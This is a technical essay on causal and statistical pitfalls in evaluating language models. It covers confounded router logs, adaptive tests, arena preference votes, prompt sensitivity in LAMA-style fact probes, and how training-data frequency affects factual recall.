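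Jin and Syrgkanis therefore combine reruns with a small experiment in which users get a model at random. The experiment measures how people on average rate a given answer to a given query. The reruns show what answers each model gives, and averaging the expected ratings of those answers gives the model's score. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that these two sources are enough to remove the bias without the log, though the log can reduce random error. The proof assumes that users' hidden traits don't affect the text the model writes or which queries enter the experiment. It doesn't cover long conversations, in which users' messages influence later answers.

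### What a few random ratings add

To test this, Jin and Syrgkanis had 20 models summarize 48 news articles, then simulated users with different tastes. They measured how far the recommended model fell short of the best one for each article, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 2,000 logged ratings, a method that used only the log fell short by 0.0128. A method that used only random ratings from the experiment fell short by 0.0170 with 20 ratings and by 0.0121 with 200, so 200 random ratings were about as useful as 2,000 confounded ones.

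These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method doesn't use the logged ratings, yet with 20 random ratings its shortfall was 0.0140 with a larger log instead of 0.0170. The log-only method also did well in this test, so the users' tastes can't have distorted its recommendations much, but a developer with only a log couldn't know this.

### Routing a small share of queries at random

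Suppose the router that never deviates starts choosing between the two models by coin toss for 5% of queries. Of every 1,000 queries, about 10 hard ones now go to the small model and 15 easy ones to the large model. On average, the small model answers 2 fewer of those hard queries correctly than the large model would have, and the large model answers 0.75 more of the easy ones correctly, so users get about one extra wrong answer per 800 queries. The service also pays for the large model on some easy queries that didn't need it.

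Assigning 5% of queries by coin toss makes the difference between the models identifiable. After 1,000 queries, the 25 that went against the routing rule each have a weight of 40, so the standard error is still about 7 points, too large to be sure of an 11-point effect. After 100,000 queries it is 0.7 points. The analyst can also compare only the 5,000 queries assigned by coin toss. This raises the standard error to about 1.2 points, but the comparison is unbiased even if nobody recorded difficulty or anything else that the router used. It requires only a record of which queries were assigned by coin toss.

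The random share can vary by kind of query. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that in finite samples the router's probabilities strongly affect the bias and variance of later estimates. In the 5% example, three quarters of the variance comes from the 10 hard queries that went to the small model. Randomizing a larger share of hard queries and a smaller share of easy ones would therefore make the estimate more precise, but it would also cause more wrong answers.

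Routers that learn from experience don't always provide this randomness. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a system that gets feedback only on the model it chose and can run with either a frozen rule or continued updates. A frozen rule that always picks the model with the best predicted result creates the positivity problem described above, and continued learning may not solve it. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) lists several standard ways to explore, including making some choices at random and favoring models whose results might turn out to be good. A router that uses the second method tries different models over time, but what it has learned so far usually determines its choice for a given query, so the propensity is still 0 or 1.

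### Tests that choose questions to suit the model

An adaptive test reverses the router's task by choosing questions for a model. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the procedure for a medical exam. The program picks the first question at random. After each answer, it updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative unused question for that level. It stops after a set number of questions or when the estimate is precise enough.

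In the simplest item response model, a question's information is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is highest at p = 0.5, so an adaptive test picks questions that the model has an even chance of getting right. Two models that would score 88% and 50% on the same medium-difficulty questions will both score close to 50% on the adaptive test, if enough suitable questions are available. Raw accuracy is then almost useless for judging which model is better.

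Truong and Koyejo suggest correcting this by propensity weighting, since the program's selection rule is known. They simulated tests that drew 30 of 200 questions at random, favoring informative ones. The raw average was biased, and the doubly robust estimator came closest to the true value. They averaged 500 repetitions before measuring the error, so their comparison reflects bias but not the noise in a single test. But the usual rule always picks the most informative question, which leaves every other question with probability 0. Positivity therefore fails after the random first question, as it does for a router that never deviates from its rule.

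Adaptive tests therefore rely on the item response model to extrapolate. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) reports each model's estimated ability instead of its accuracy, which gives different credit for different questions. Models with equal accuracy can therefore receive different estimates. In an example from *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), two models were both right 83.3% of the time but differed in estimated ability because they had answered different questions correctly. Such estimates are only as accurate as the assumed properties of the questions, including their difficulty.

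A simpler solution is to choose a small set of informative questions in advance and give the same set to every model. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) examines this option, among others. The questions suit each model less well, but differences in question difficulty can't confound the comparison.

### Platforms where users choose the prompts

On preference platforms such as Chatbot Arena, a user writes a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. Both models answer the same prompt, so difficulty is constant within each vote. Difficulty can still bias a ranking if some pairs of models get easy or hard prompts more often than other pairs do. Suppose model A beats model B in 50% of votes on easy prompts and 80% on hard ones, and half of all prompts are hard. A's win rate over all prompts should be 65%, but if the platform shows this pair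 with easy prompts 90% of the time, the raw win rate will be 53%.

Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, extend the doubly robust approach to such votes. They predict the result of each possible match from the prompt and correct the predictions with actual votes, weighted by the inverse of the probability that the pair received a vote on that prompt. In simulations with 1,000 prompts, 95% intervals for the average win rates contained the true values 94% of the time with the correction and 17% without it.

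They also applied the method to 32,980 Chatbot Arena prompts and 20 models. The rankings were broadly similar to an earlier one, but the uncorrected intervals had almost no width, which would greatly overstate the certainty that the votes support. The 20 models form 190 possible pairs, with an average of only about 174 prompts per pair. The researchers described each prompt by its vocabulary and an estimate of its toxicity, so the adjustment accounts for difficulty only to the extent that the wording reflects it.

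If some pairs rarely appear with some kinds of prompt, the weights become unstable, as they do for a router. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues suggest that platforms can choose pairs to make the ranking as precise as possible, while still choosing a small share at random as a safeguard. In their simulations, optimizing the choice reduced the error in average win rates by about 8% compared with choosing at random, a difference well within the reported uncertainty. A platform that picks all its pairs at random would therefore lose little precision, and it would know every propensity exactly.

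## Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge

A router sends different questions to different models, but tests of factual knowledge usually give every model the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't favor one model over another. These tests also give every model the same prompts, though, and a prompt may suit some models better than others. So a wrong answer can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that the prompt failed to elicit it.

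Much of the early work on this problem used LAMA, a test that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. Each fact in LAMA consists of a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). Each relation has one hand-written template, such as "X was born in ___". The experimenter inserts the subject's name and counts the answer as correct if the model's most probable word for the blank is the object. Later studies mostly use the part of LAMA drawn from the database Wikidata, which has up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations. The smaller version of BERT, an early Google model that learned to fill in hidden words, gets 31.1% of these facts right.

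Petroni and colleagues treated this accuracy as a lower bound on the facts the model had stored, because better prompts might elicit more. But a model can also guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Italy without having stored anything about that person. Two studies of now long-superseded models developed methods to address prompt choice and guessing.

### Eleven variables and three back-door paths

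Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, drew a causal graph of the whole testing process. The treatment is the language model, M, and the outcome is its measured performance, E. Nine other variables connect them:

- **Training.** The distribution of training sources (Dₐ) and the way people use language (L) determine the training text (C), which determines the model.
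- **Prompt.** The relation (R) and L determine the prompt (P).
- **Test items.** The distribution of available facts (D_b) and the relation determine which facts are in the test (T). These facts and L determine the names that appear in the test (X), such as "America" or "the U.S."
- **Measurement.** The model and the prompt together form a predictor (I), and its answers about X determine E.

The effect of interest runs along M → I → E. Cao and colleagues identify three back-door paths, each of which they associate with a bias:

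1. M ← C ← L → P → I → E (prompt preference)
2. M ← C ← L → X → E (the choice of names)
3. M ← C ← Dₐ → D_b → T → X → E (overlap between the training text and the test)

To measure the first bias, they wrote at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations. On the relation between a person and the languages they speak, BERT-large's accuracy ranged from 3.90% to 65.44% depending on the prompt. Its average accuracy over all relations was 23.5% with the worst prompts, 39.1% with LAMA's own prompts and 46.7% with the best. The ranking of the four models they tested changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations.

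To test for the second bias, they kept the prompt the same and changed the subject's name. BERT-large completed a sentence about the capital of the U.S. with "Washington", but answered "Chicago" when the sentence said "America" instead. With up to five names per subject, each model gave the same answer under every name for fewer than 40% of the facts on average.

The third bias concerns earlier claims that GPT-style models are worse than BERT at recalling facts. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, but GPT-2's did not. Cao and colleagues trained both models further on 99,000 sentences, a mix of Wikipedia passages related to LAMA's facts and the kind of web text GPT-2 was trained on.

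| Further training | BERT-large | GPT-2 medium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 22.6% | 16.5 points |
| Web text only | 33.1% | 22.1% | 11.0 points |
| Wikipedia passages only | 42.5% | 33.1% | 9.4 points |

The gap narrowed when both models received the same further training. But web text alone produced most of the narrowing, because it lowered BERT's score.

This experiment also doesn't measure the back-door path, because it changes the training text, which affects performance through the model itself (C → M → I → E). A model that learned a fact from Wikipedia does know it, so the overlap doesn't bias a measurement of what this particular model knows. It does bias a comparison of BERT's design with GPT-2's, because the developers chose each model's design and training text together. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators need to decide whether they are assessing the design,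 the text or both.

### Averaging over prompts and names

The general distributions L, Dₐ and D_b are unobservable, so Cao and colleagues adjust for P and X instead. The model affects neither of them, and together they block all three paths. The adjustment formula is the one from the 1,000-question example, with prompts and names in place of difficulty:

P(E | do(M = m), R = r) = Σ_p Σ_x P(p, x) × P(E | m, r, p, x)

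Nobody can list every valid prompt, so they draw a sample of prompts and names and give each the same weight.

The method was tested by ranking eight models 1,000 times, each time on 20 randomly chosen relations. With LAMA's own prompts and names, the most common ranking of all eight models occurred in 25.5% of the runs. The figure was 5.5% with one random choice of prompts and names per run, and 68.5% with the adjustment.

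An average of several prompts varies less than a single random prompt, so some increase in stability was inevitable. A stable ranking isn't necessarily right, because the ranking depends on how much weight each kind of prompt gets. Suppose model A answers 60% of questions correctly with encyclopedic prompts and 30% with conversational ones, while model B answers 42% with either. If both kinds of prompt count equally, A leads by 45% to 42%. If 70% of real prompts are conversational and the weights reflect that, A's score falls to 39% and B leads. With enough prompts, the ranking would be stable under either weighting.

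The original test also may not have been confounded. If every model gets the same prompts and names, P and X are constant, so the first two paths can't create an association between model and score. The test correctly measures how the models compare on those prompts. The error is to treat a result about one prompt as a result about prompts in general. Averaging over prompts therefore mainly changes what is measured rather than removing a bias, and the result applies only to the chosen set of prompts and weights.

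### Facts that a model can guess

An alternative to averaging is to search for prompts that better reveal what a model has stored. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) compares three automated methods. LPAQA collects and paraphrases candidate prompts and keeps those that work best. AutoPrompt searches for any sequence of words that produces correct answers, even a meaningless one. OptiPrompt, which the paper introduces, replaces the words of the prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts these directly. All three methods tune the prompts on Wikidata facts that are not in LAMA.

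OptiPrompt raised BERT's accuracy from 31.1% to 48.6%. If accuracy were a lower bound on stored facts, this would mean that BERT had stored many more facts than the hand-written prompts had shown. But some of the gain might come from patterns in the facts used to tune the prompts. For example, a thousand birthplaces show which cities are common answers, even though knowing that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell you where John Donne was born.

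Zhong and colleagues found that such patterns are enough to answer a sizable share of LAMA's questions. A program that always gives the most common answer for a relation gets 17.3% of LAMA right without using a language model. One that also learns associations between names and answers gets 24.6% right. For example, it learns that an organization with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA.

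Researchers tested whether prompts exploit these patterns by running the same search on a network with BERT's structure but random parameters. Such a network has stored no facts, so any correct answer must come from tuning the prompt. OptiPrompt still obtained some correct answers. AutoPrompt obtained none, but on the real BERT it found a string of unrelated words that made the model answer "bishop" to every question about the position a person had held.

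They then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three controls predicts it: the name-association program, a BERT network with all its parameters reset to random values before training on the tuning facts, or a BERT network with only its word representations reset before that training. The remaining facts are hard.

| Prompts | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
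|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but only 2.4 on hard ones, so most of its advantage probably comes from better guessing. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on hard facts, which is better evidence that it elicits stored knowledge.

Averaging over prompts can't separate guessing from recall the way splitting facts by difficulty can. Suppose a model knows 25% of the easy facts and 25% of the hard ones, and guesses the rest from names and common answers. Its guesses are right for 60% of the easy facts it doesn't know and for none of the hard ones. It then scores 70% on easy facts, 25% on hard ones and 39% overall. If it makes the same guesses under every prompt, its average over 100 prompts will also be 39%, and only its score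 on hard facts will match the 25% it knows.

Zhong and colleagues point out that some hard facts may still be predictable from patterns that their controls missed, and that a prompt may exploit the tuning facts better when used with the full BERT. A model may also know an easy fact, so the split between easy and hard facts can't show how it arrived at any particular answer. Common answers are usually wrong for the hard facts because of how the researchers selected those facts. Both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica, the most common answer for continents, so a tuned prompt can hide a fact that the model knows.

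Later work confirms that a model can repeat a guess even when the question is reworded. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, asked models about invented people, so the models could not have memorized the answers. For each of three models, including Llama 2 13B, the researchers collected more than 8,000 answers that matched a known cue, such as the apparent nationality of a name, and ranked in the model's top three under at least five paraphrases. They also examined 1,209 correct completions by GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts, and judged that 510 probably relied on such cues.

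Experiments that hide words in the test sentence also suggest that a model can fill in the blank correctly without drawing on stored knowledge of the relation. In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) hid different words in Wikipedia sentences and measured the drop in the right answer's score, defined as one divided by its rank among the model's predictions. For BERT-large, hiding the words nearest the blank lowered the score by 0.41, compared with 0.16 for the words that determine the answer and 0.10 for random words.

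### Estimating an average over many prompts

Current benchmarks mostly use whole questions, but the choice of prompt still affects scores. Drawing a new prompt for each question is a simple way to reduce this effect. In *Instance-level Randomization*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this by varying the worked examples, the task description, the format and the labels of the answer options.

Using a new prompt for each question reduces the error that the choice of prompt adds to the average score. Suppose a prompt is equally likely to raise or lower a model's accuracy by 5 points. If the experimenter uses one prompt for the whole test, the score will be off by 5 points however many questions there are. With a new prompt for each of 100 questions, the errors mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of 0.5 points from this source. In the experiments, reducing the standard deviation of the average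 score to 2 points took about 3 runs instead of 6.5, partly because the new method varied several features at once and the older one did not.

This design supports a claim about the average over the sampled prompts but gives little information about any one prompt, since each appears with only a few questions.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the score of every prompt separately. Their method, PromptEval, uses an item response model in which prompts take the place of test-takers:

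log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the prompt − difficulty of the question

PromptEval needs a difficulty term because it tries each prompt on only a few questions. On a subject with 250 questions, a budget of two ordinary runs (500 answers) gives each of 100 prompts five questions. A prompt that happened to get five easy ones would look perfect. PromptEval estimates difficulty from the answers under all the prompts, predicts the missing results and combines them with the observed ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, this budget was enough to estimate the distribution of scores across 100 prompts accurately, though the estimates were better for the median than for the extremes.

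The formula assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. If a prompt helps on history questions but hurts on algebra questions, the formula will predict its results incorrectly for both, and the proof that the estimates converge to the true values no longer applies.

On MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues found that scores with the best and worst prompts typically differed by about 10 points within a subject, but by much less when averaged over all 57 subjects. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first among 15 models with every prompt. An average over many subjects can therefore support a claim about which model is best even if the results for single subjects can't.

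Such averages also require every prompt to test the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and holds the task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method constant across prompts. A prompt telling a model that it has mastered a concept would not belong in the average if that sentence also changes how the model approaches the question.

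### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, separate the effects of difficulty and wording by giving each question in many versions. They add typos, spaces, irrelevant context and paraphrases, and then divide the variance of correctness into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

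Variance in a model's results comes partly from how difficult each question is for the model and partly from changes in its answers across versions of the same question. Those changes in answers accounted for about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A single type of change to the questions altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

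Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the second part also includes random variation between runs, and they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt. The share also depends on how much a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty, so it is a poor basis for comparing sensitivity to wording across benchmarks. If the questions are all about equally difficult, even a modest sensitivity will account for most of the total variance.

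The size of the effect depends on the type of change. For Claude Opus 4.5, the most harmful word-level change, such as adding typos, lowered accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the drops were 9.3 and 5.7 points.

### Claims about the best available prompt

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest treating the 95th percentile of the scores as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve. This applies only to the prompts in the pool, and a better prompt may exist outside it. But if an experimenter reports the highest measured score instead, chance will tend to inflate it, as it did for the top-ranked concepts in Okita's test.

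*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt often changes with test conditions, especially when the budget is small. Ranking prompts by the lower end of their confidence intervals makes the choice more reliable when scores are noisy. The chosen prompt still needs to be scored on new questions, as in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*.

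To show that a model has stored facts, an experimenter needs to test it on new questions and also run a control that has the same tuning data but no stored facts, such as the network with random parameters. The control is needed because tuned prompts can learn which answers are common. OptiPrompt's prompts did this even though the facts used to tune them did not overlap with LAMA.

### Any wording or every wording

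The best prompt may also differ from question to question. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, measure the share of equivalent wordings under which a model answers each question correctly, which they call the question's accessibility, A. From it they calculate the chance of at least one success, or of success every time, in k attempts with different wordings:

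at least one success = average over questions of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ

success every time = average over questions of Aᵏ

Suppose one model answers half the questions correctly under every wording and the rest under none, while a second model answers every question correctly under half of its wordings. Both average 50%. With five attempts per question, the first model succeeds at least once on 50% of the questions and every time on the same 50%. The second succeeds at least once on about 97% and every time on about 3%.

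Real models show milder versions of this contrast. Faghih and colleagues found 118 pairs of models whose average scores on a benchmark were within 2 points of each other. In 53% of these pairs, one model was better at succeeding at least once and the other at succeeding every time. To check that wording was responsible, they compared repeated answers to the same wording. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, two answers by Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings.

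SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is the study's closest benchmark to LAMA. For the median model, the result depended on the wording for only 6% of SimpleQA questions, compared with 37% of MMLU questions. But most SimpleQA questions were too hard for these models under any wording, so the low figure doesn't show that factual recall is generally robust to rewording.

Counting a question as known if the model answers any wording correctly also rewards guessing. On a four-option test with five wordings per question, a model that guesses independently each time will answer at least one wording correctly for 76% of the questions. Requiring correct answers to every wording reduces this to 0.1%, but excludes facts that the model can recall only with some wordings.

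*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored from facts it can recall, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the fact in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original passage. It counts as knowing the fact if it can answer all four questions that are asked without the passage, including two that ask for the subject instead of the object. The model attempts each task or question eight times and passes if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but frontier models failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first.

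Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, not storage, is now the main limit on factual accuracy. But the difference between the two rules could account for much of the gap. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each task or question independently, it would pass at least one of two tasks for 99% of the facts and all four questions for 66%, even if the original passage gave no help. A model that passes one question about a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the rules probably explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests. Reporting the pass rate for each task and question separately would show how much of the gap remains without the rules.

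The effect of reasoning is easier to interpret, because the same rule decides whether a model knows a fact with and without it. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. The model would probably have recalled some of these facts on a second attempt without reasoning, since the researchers selected facts it had failed to recall the first time.

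## How often a fact appears in the training data

A prompt can only bring out facts that a model has stored, and models do better on facts that appeared often in their training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM on trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant training documents to more than 55% on those with about 10,000. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that recall rises with model size and with the number of publications on a topic. It describes this result as correlational and says that only controlled training experiments could show that frequency improves recall.

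The treatment is the number of times a fact appears in the training text, and researchers normally don't assign it. Facts about famous people and places appear often, but they may also be easier for other reasons. For example, the answer may be a large city that the model would have guessed anyway. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) points out that text about other facts can also contain enough information for an educated guess, and there is more such text about famous subjects.

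Suppose a model correctly answers 60% of questions about common facts and 20% of questions about rare ones. Suppose also that it would have answered 30% of the common-fact questions correctly if those facts had appeared in its training data as rarely as the others. Frequency then accounts for 30 points of the 40-point gap, and difficulty for the other 10. The test measures the 60% and the 20% but not the 30%, because nobody has trained a model on data in which the common facts are rare.

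### Counting relevant documents

Kandpal and colleagues used software that recognizes the people, places and things named in a text. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

A count of documents that mention both Dante and Florence can include some that don't say he was born there. When researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information. If a third of the counted documents state the fact, a count of 1,000 means about 330 exposures to it, and learning looks three times slower than it is. If that share varies between questions, the errors will also tend to flatten the measured relationship between frequency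 and accuracy.

Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, built a more accurate index by labelling what each passage of Wikipedia mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and trained 12 small models on the same text. Over 97% of the passages they retrieved were relevant, compared with as few as 27% when they searched for names and aliases as plain text. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mention either one, and better than the subject's page views.

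Kandpal and colleagues similarly found that, among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer rose with the number of documents about the subject alone or the answer alone. This is some evidence that fame isn't the whole explanation. If it were, accuracy should have been higher for famous subjects even when few documents connected them to the answer.

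### Whether questions about rare facts are harder

Kandpal and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained their result by looking at human accuracy on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Five people had answered each question, and the researchers scored each person's answer against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers concluded that these questions are not simply harder.

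But the people could read the relevant Wikipedia text. Their accuracy shows how hard it is to find an answer on a page, and Kandpal and colleagues note that pages about rarer subjects are shorter. When the researchers gave language models the relevant paragraph, the models also did better on rare facts. Neither result measures how hard a fact is to learn from training text or to recall without help, the kind of difficulty that could bias the comparison.

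Other evidence on difficulty is mixed. *NanoKnow* (2026) counted how often each answer appeared in the public training data of nanochat, a small language model. The model was more than twice as accurate on frequent answers as on rare ones. Accuracy also rose with frequency when the model could read a supporting text, though less steeply, so frequent answers may be easier for reasons besides memory. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) found that, in two university subjects, the relative frequency of the correct option in large text collections was not enough to predict how many students chose it.

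Rare facts may also be harder to recall even when a model has stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the least viewed fifth. The two groups differed by only about 5 percentage points in the share of facts stored, but by much more in the share of stored facts that models could recall directly.

### Adjusting for corpus statistics

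Retraining a model on altered text would be the most direct test, but Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) considered it highly impractical for large models. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, they instead applied back-door adjustment to 32 models from the BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa families, using fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in ___".

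In the causal graph, facts about the world influence the number of times a subject and an object appear together. The facts, these counts and the choice of wording determine the sentences in the training text. The training text determines the model, and the model and the test prompt determine the prediction. Wording also influences the prediction through a second path, because some objects appear especially often with a given phrase.

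The researchers estimated the effects of three features of the training text:

| Feature of the training text | Variables adjusted for | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence appears | Wording, fact, subject–object count | 2.95 | 4.14 | 5.39 |
| The object is the most common one with this wording | Whether the exact sentence appears | 12.42 | 9.27 | 16.62 |
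| The object is the most common one with this subject | Subject–object count, in five bands | 18.54 | 19.81 | 5.83 |

The effects are in percentage points. Elazar and colleagues trained the RoBERTa model themselves, because the original's training data were not public.

The outcome is whether the model predicts a particular object, whether or not that object is the right answer. In an example from Elazar and colleagues, Obama appears most often with Chicago, so a model that relied on co-occurrence would give Chicago as his birthplace. To test for this, they also wrote 194 prompts that change the meaning of the original but call for the same kind of answer, such as "X is not located in Y". A model that gives the same answer to the original and altered prompts is probably ignoring the wording.

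They paired each case with a similar one. For the last row of the table, they compared a subject's most common object with its second most common object. After adjustment, BERT-base predicted the most common object 18.54 points more often than the second. The comparison holds the subject and the prompt fixed, much as question fixed effects do, so an obscure subject or an awkward prompt can't bias it.

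The effects varied a lot between relations. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, the effect of the most common object was 57.6 points for capitals but only 1.9 for places of birth, so the Obama example comes from a relation with a weak effect. As a check, the researchers calculated that a model that always answered correctly would show an effect of 0.23 points. Networks with random parameters also showed almost no effect of subject–object co-occurrence.

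The calculation assumes that no unmeasured variable affects both treatment and outcome. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. A sensitivity analysis would estimate how large a hidden bias could be, but they leave that to future work. One possible confounder is how common the object is overall. For example, London appears with many subjects, and a model may also favor London whatever the subject. Pairing holds the subject fixed but compares two different objects, so it doesn't remove this bias.

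The adjustment for the subject–object count is also coarse. The top band includes every count above 1,000, so Paris and France, which appear together in 31,535 sentences, fall in the same band as Paris and Germany, which appear together in 3,042. Part of the estimated effect of ranking first may therefore come from the count itself.

This study gives good evidence that co-occurrence influences which answer a model chooses. It doesn't estimate how much more accurate the model would be if a fact appeared more often. Pairing can't provide that estimate, because each fact has only one frequency in a given training text, so comparing frequencies means comparing different facts.

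### Retraining with documents removed

Researchers can observe the same fact at two frequencies by changing the training text. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then grouped trivia questions by their number of relevant documents, sampled 100 questions from each group, deleted all the relevant documents for those questions and trained a new model on the remaining text.

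Accuracy fell substantially on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but hardly changed on those that had few, where both models did poorly. Both models answered the same questions, so differences between questions can't explain the fall.

However, the deletions removed about 30% of C4, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall. They therefore examine only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a general decline affects those questions too. If shorter training alone made the model lose a tenth of its correct answers, accuracy would fall by 5 points in a group that started at 50% and by half a point in one that started at 5%. This resembles the reported pattern, though a slight decline could explain only a small part of a large drop. Measuring the change on questions whose documents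 remained would show how much of the drop came from the general decline.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made smaller changes and included such a control. They used OLMo 2, whose developers published its training data and many intermediate versions. They looked for facts that the model first got right at a certain point in training and kept getting right. They then went back to the previous saved version, replaced documents in the next batch of training text and repeated that stretch of training.

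Replacing the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on the selected facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of a program that always gives the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either one stopped the learning completely, but changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the batch. Moving relevant documents into an earlier batch raised accuracy on facts the model would otherwise have learned later. In all these experiments, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

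The remaining accuracy doesn't show that frequency is unimportant, because earlier training batches may have mentioned the same facts. The model may also have learned them from documents that connect the subject and the object indirectly.

These experiments also show why the comparison model needs retraining. In a related test with multiple-choice questions, the researchers selected questions that the original model had just learned to answer. When they repeated the same training on the same data, the new models answered only 78% to 90% of these questions correctly, because of small differences in how the computers carried out the calculations. If the researchers had compared the altered runs with the original model, they would have wrongly attributed this 10 to 22 point drop to the altered text. They compared them with the repeated runs instead, and found that replacing documents that a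 keyword search had ranked as relevant lowered accuracy by 13 to 42 points, depending on the model and test.

Retraining removes the influence of difficulty on frequency. Unlike back-door adjustment, it doesn't require measuring difficulty or the other confounders. But deleting a document also deletes everything else in it, so retraining measures the effect of whole documents rather than of stating one fact. Nadkarni and colleagues warn that large deletions can also change word frequencies and the mix of subjects.

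Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Kandpal and colleagues had to train a second complete model to compare two versions of the text. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided most of that compute by repeating only 150 or 500 training steps, but their results cover one short period early in training.

### Inserting facts at random

An experimenter who adds new facts to the training data can choose their frequencies at random. Because the frequencies then don't depend on difficulty, P(D | T = t) equals P(D), so facts that appear 100 times are on average as hard as those that appear once. The conditional formula and the adjustment formula therefore have the same weights, and the raw difference in accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the effect of frequency. Inventing the facts ensures that the model hasn't already seen them elsewhere.

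Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Hubble* because it is hard to tell from observation alone whether a model memorized a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. They inserted book passages, test questions, invented biographies and other texts into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller, 100-billion-token training set.

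After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller training set could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the prompt gave only the person's name. The measured effect of frequency therefore depends on the prompt.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured learning over a wider range. They invented 2,048 facts, such as "Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks", and wrote 200 to 300 short documents about each one in each language. They trained models with 360 million parameters on the facts at different rates of exposure, then tested the models with new multiple-choice questions about them. Accuracy rose from 34% with no exposure to 96%. Most of the gain came in the first 300 exposures,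 and accuracy levelled off around 1,000.

In the main experiments, which tested learning across languages, Gaber and colleagues divided the facts into 16 groups of 128 and gave each group 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 exposures in each of two languages. If the division was random, differences in difficulty add noise but no bias. If the chance of a correct answer varies between facts with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a group's average difficulty will typically be off by about 1.8 points, which is small compared with a rise of 62 points.

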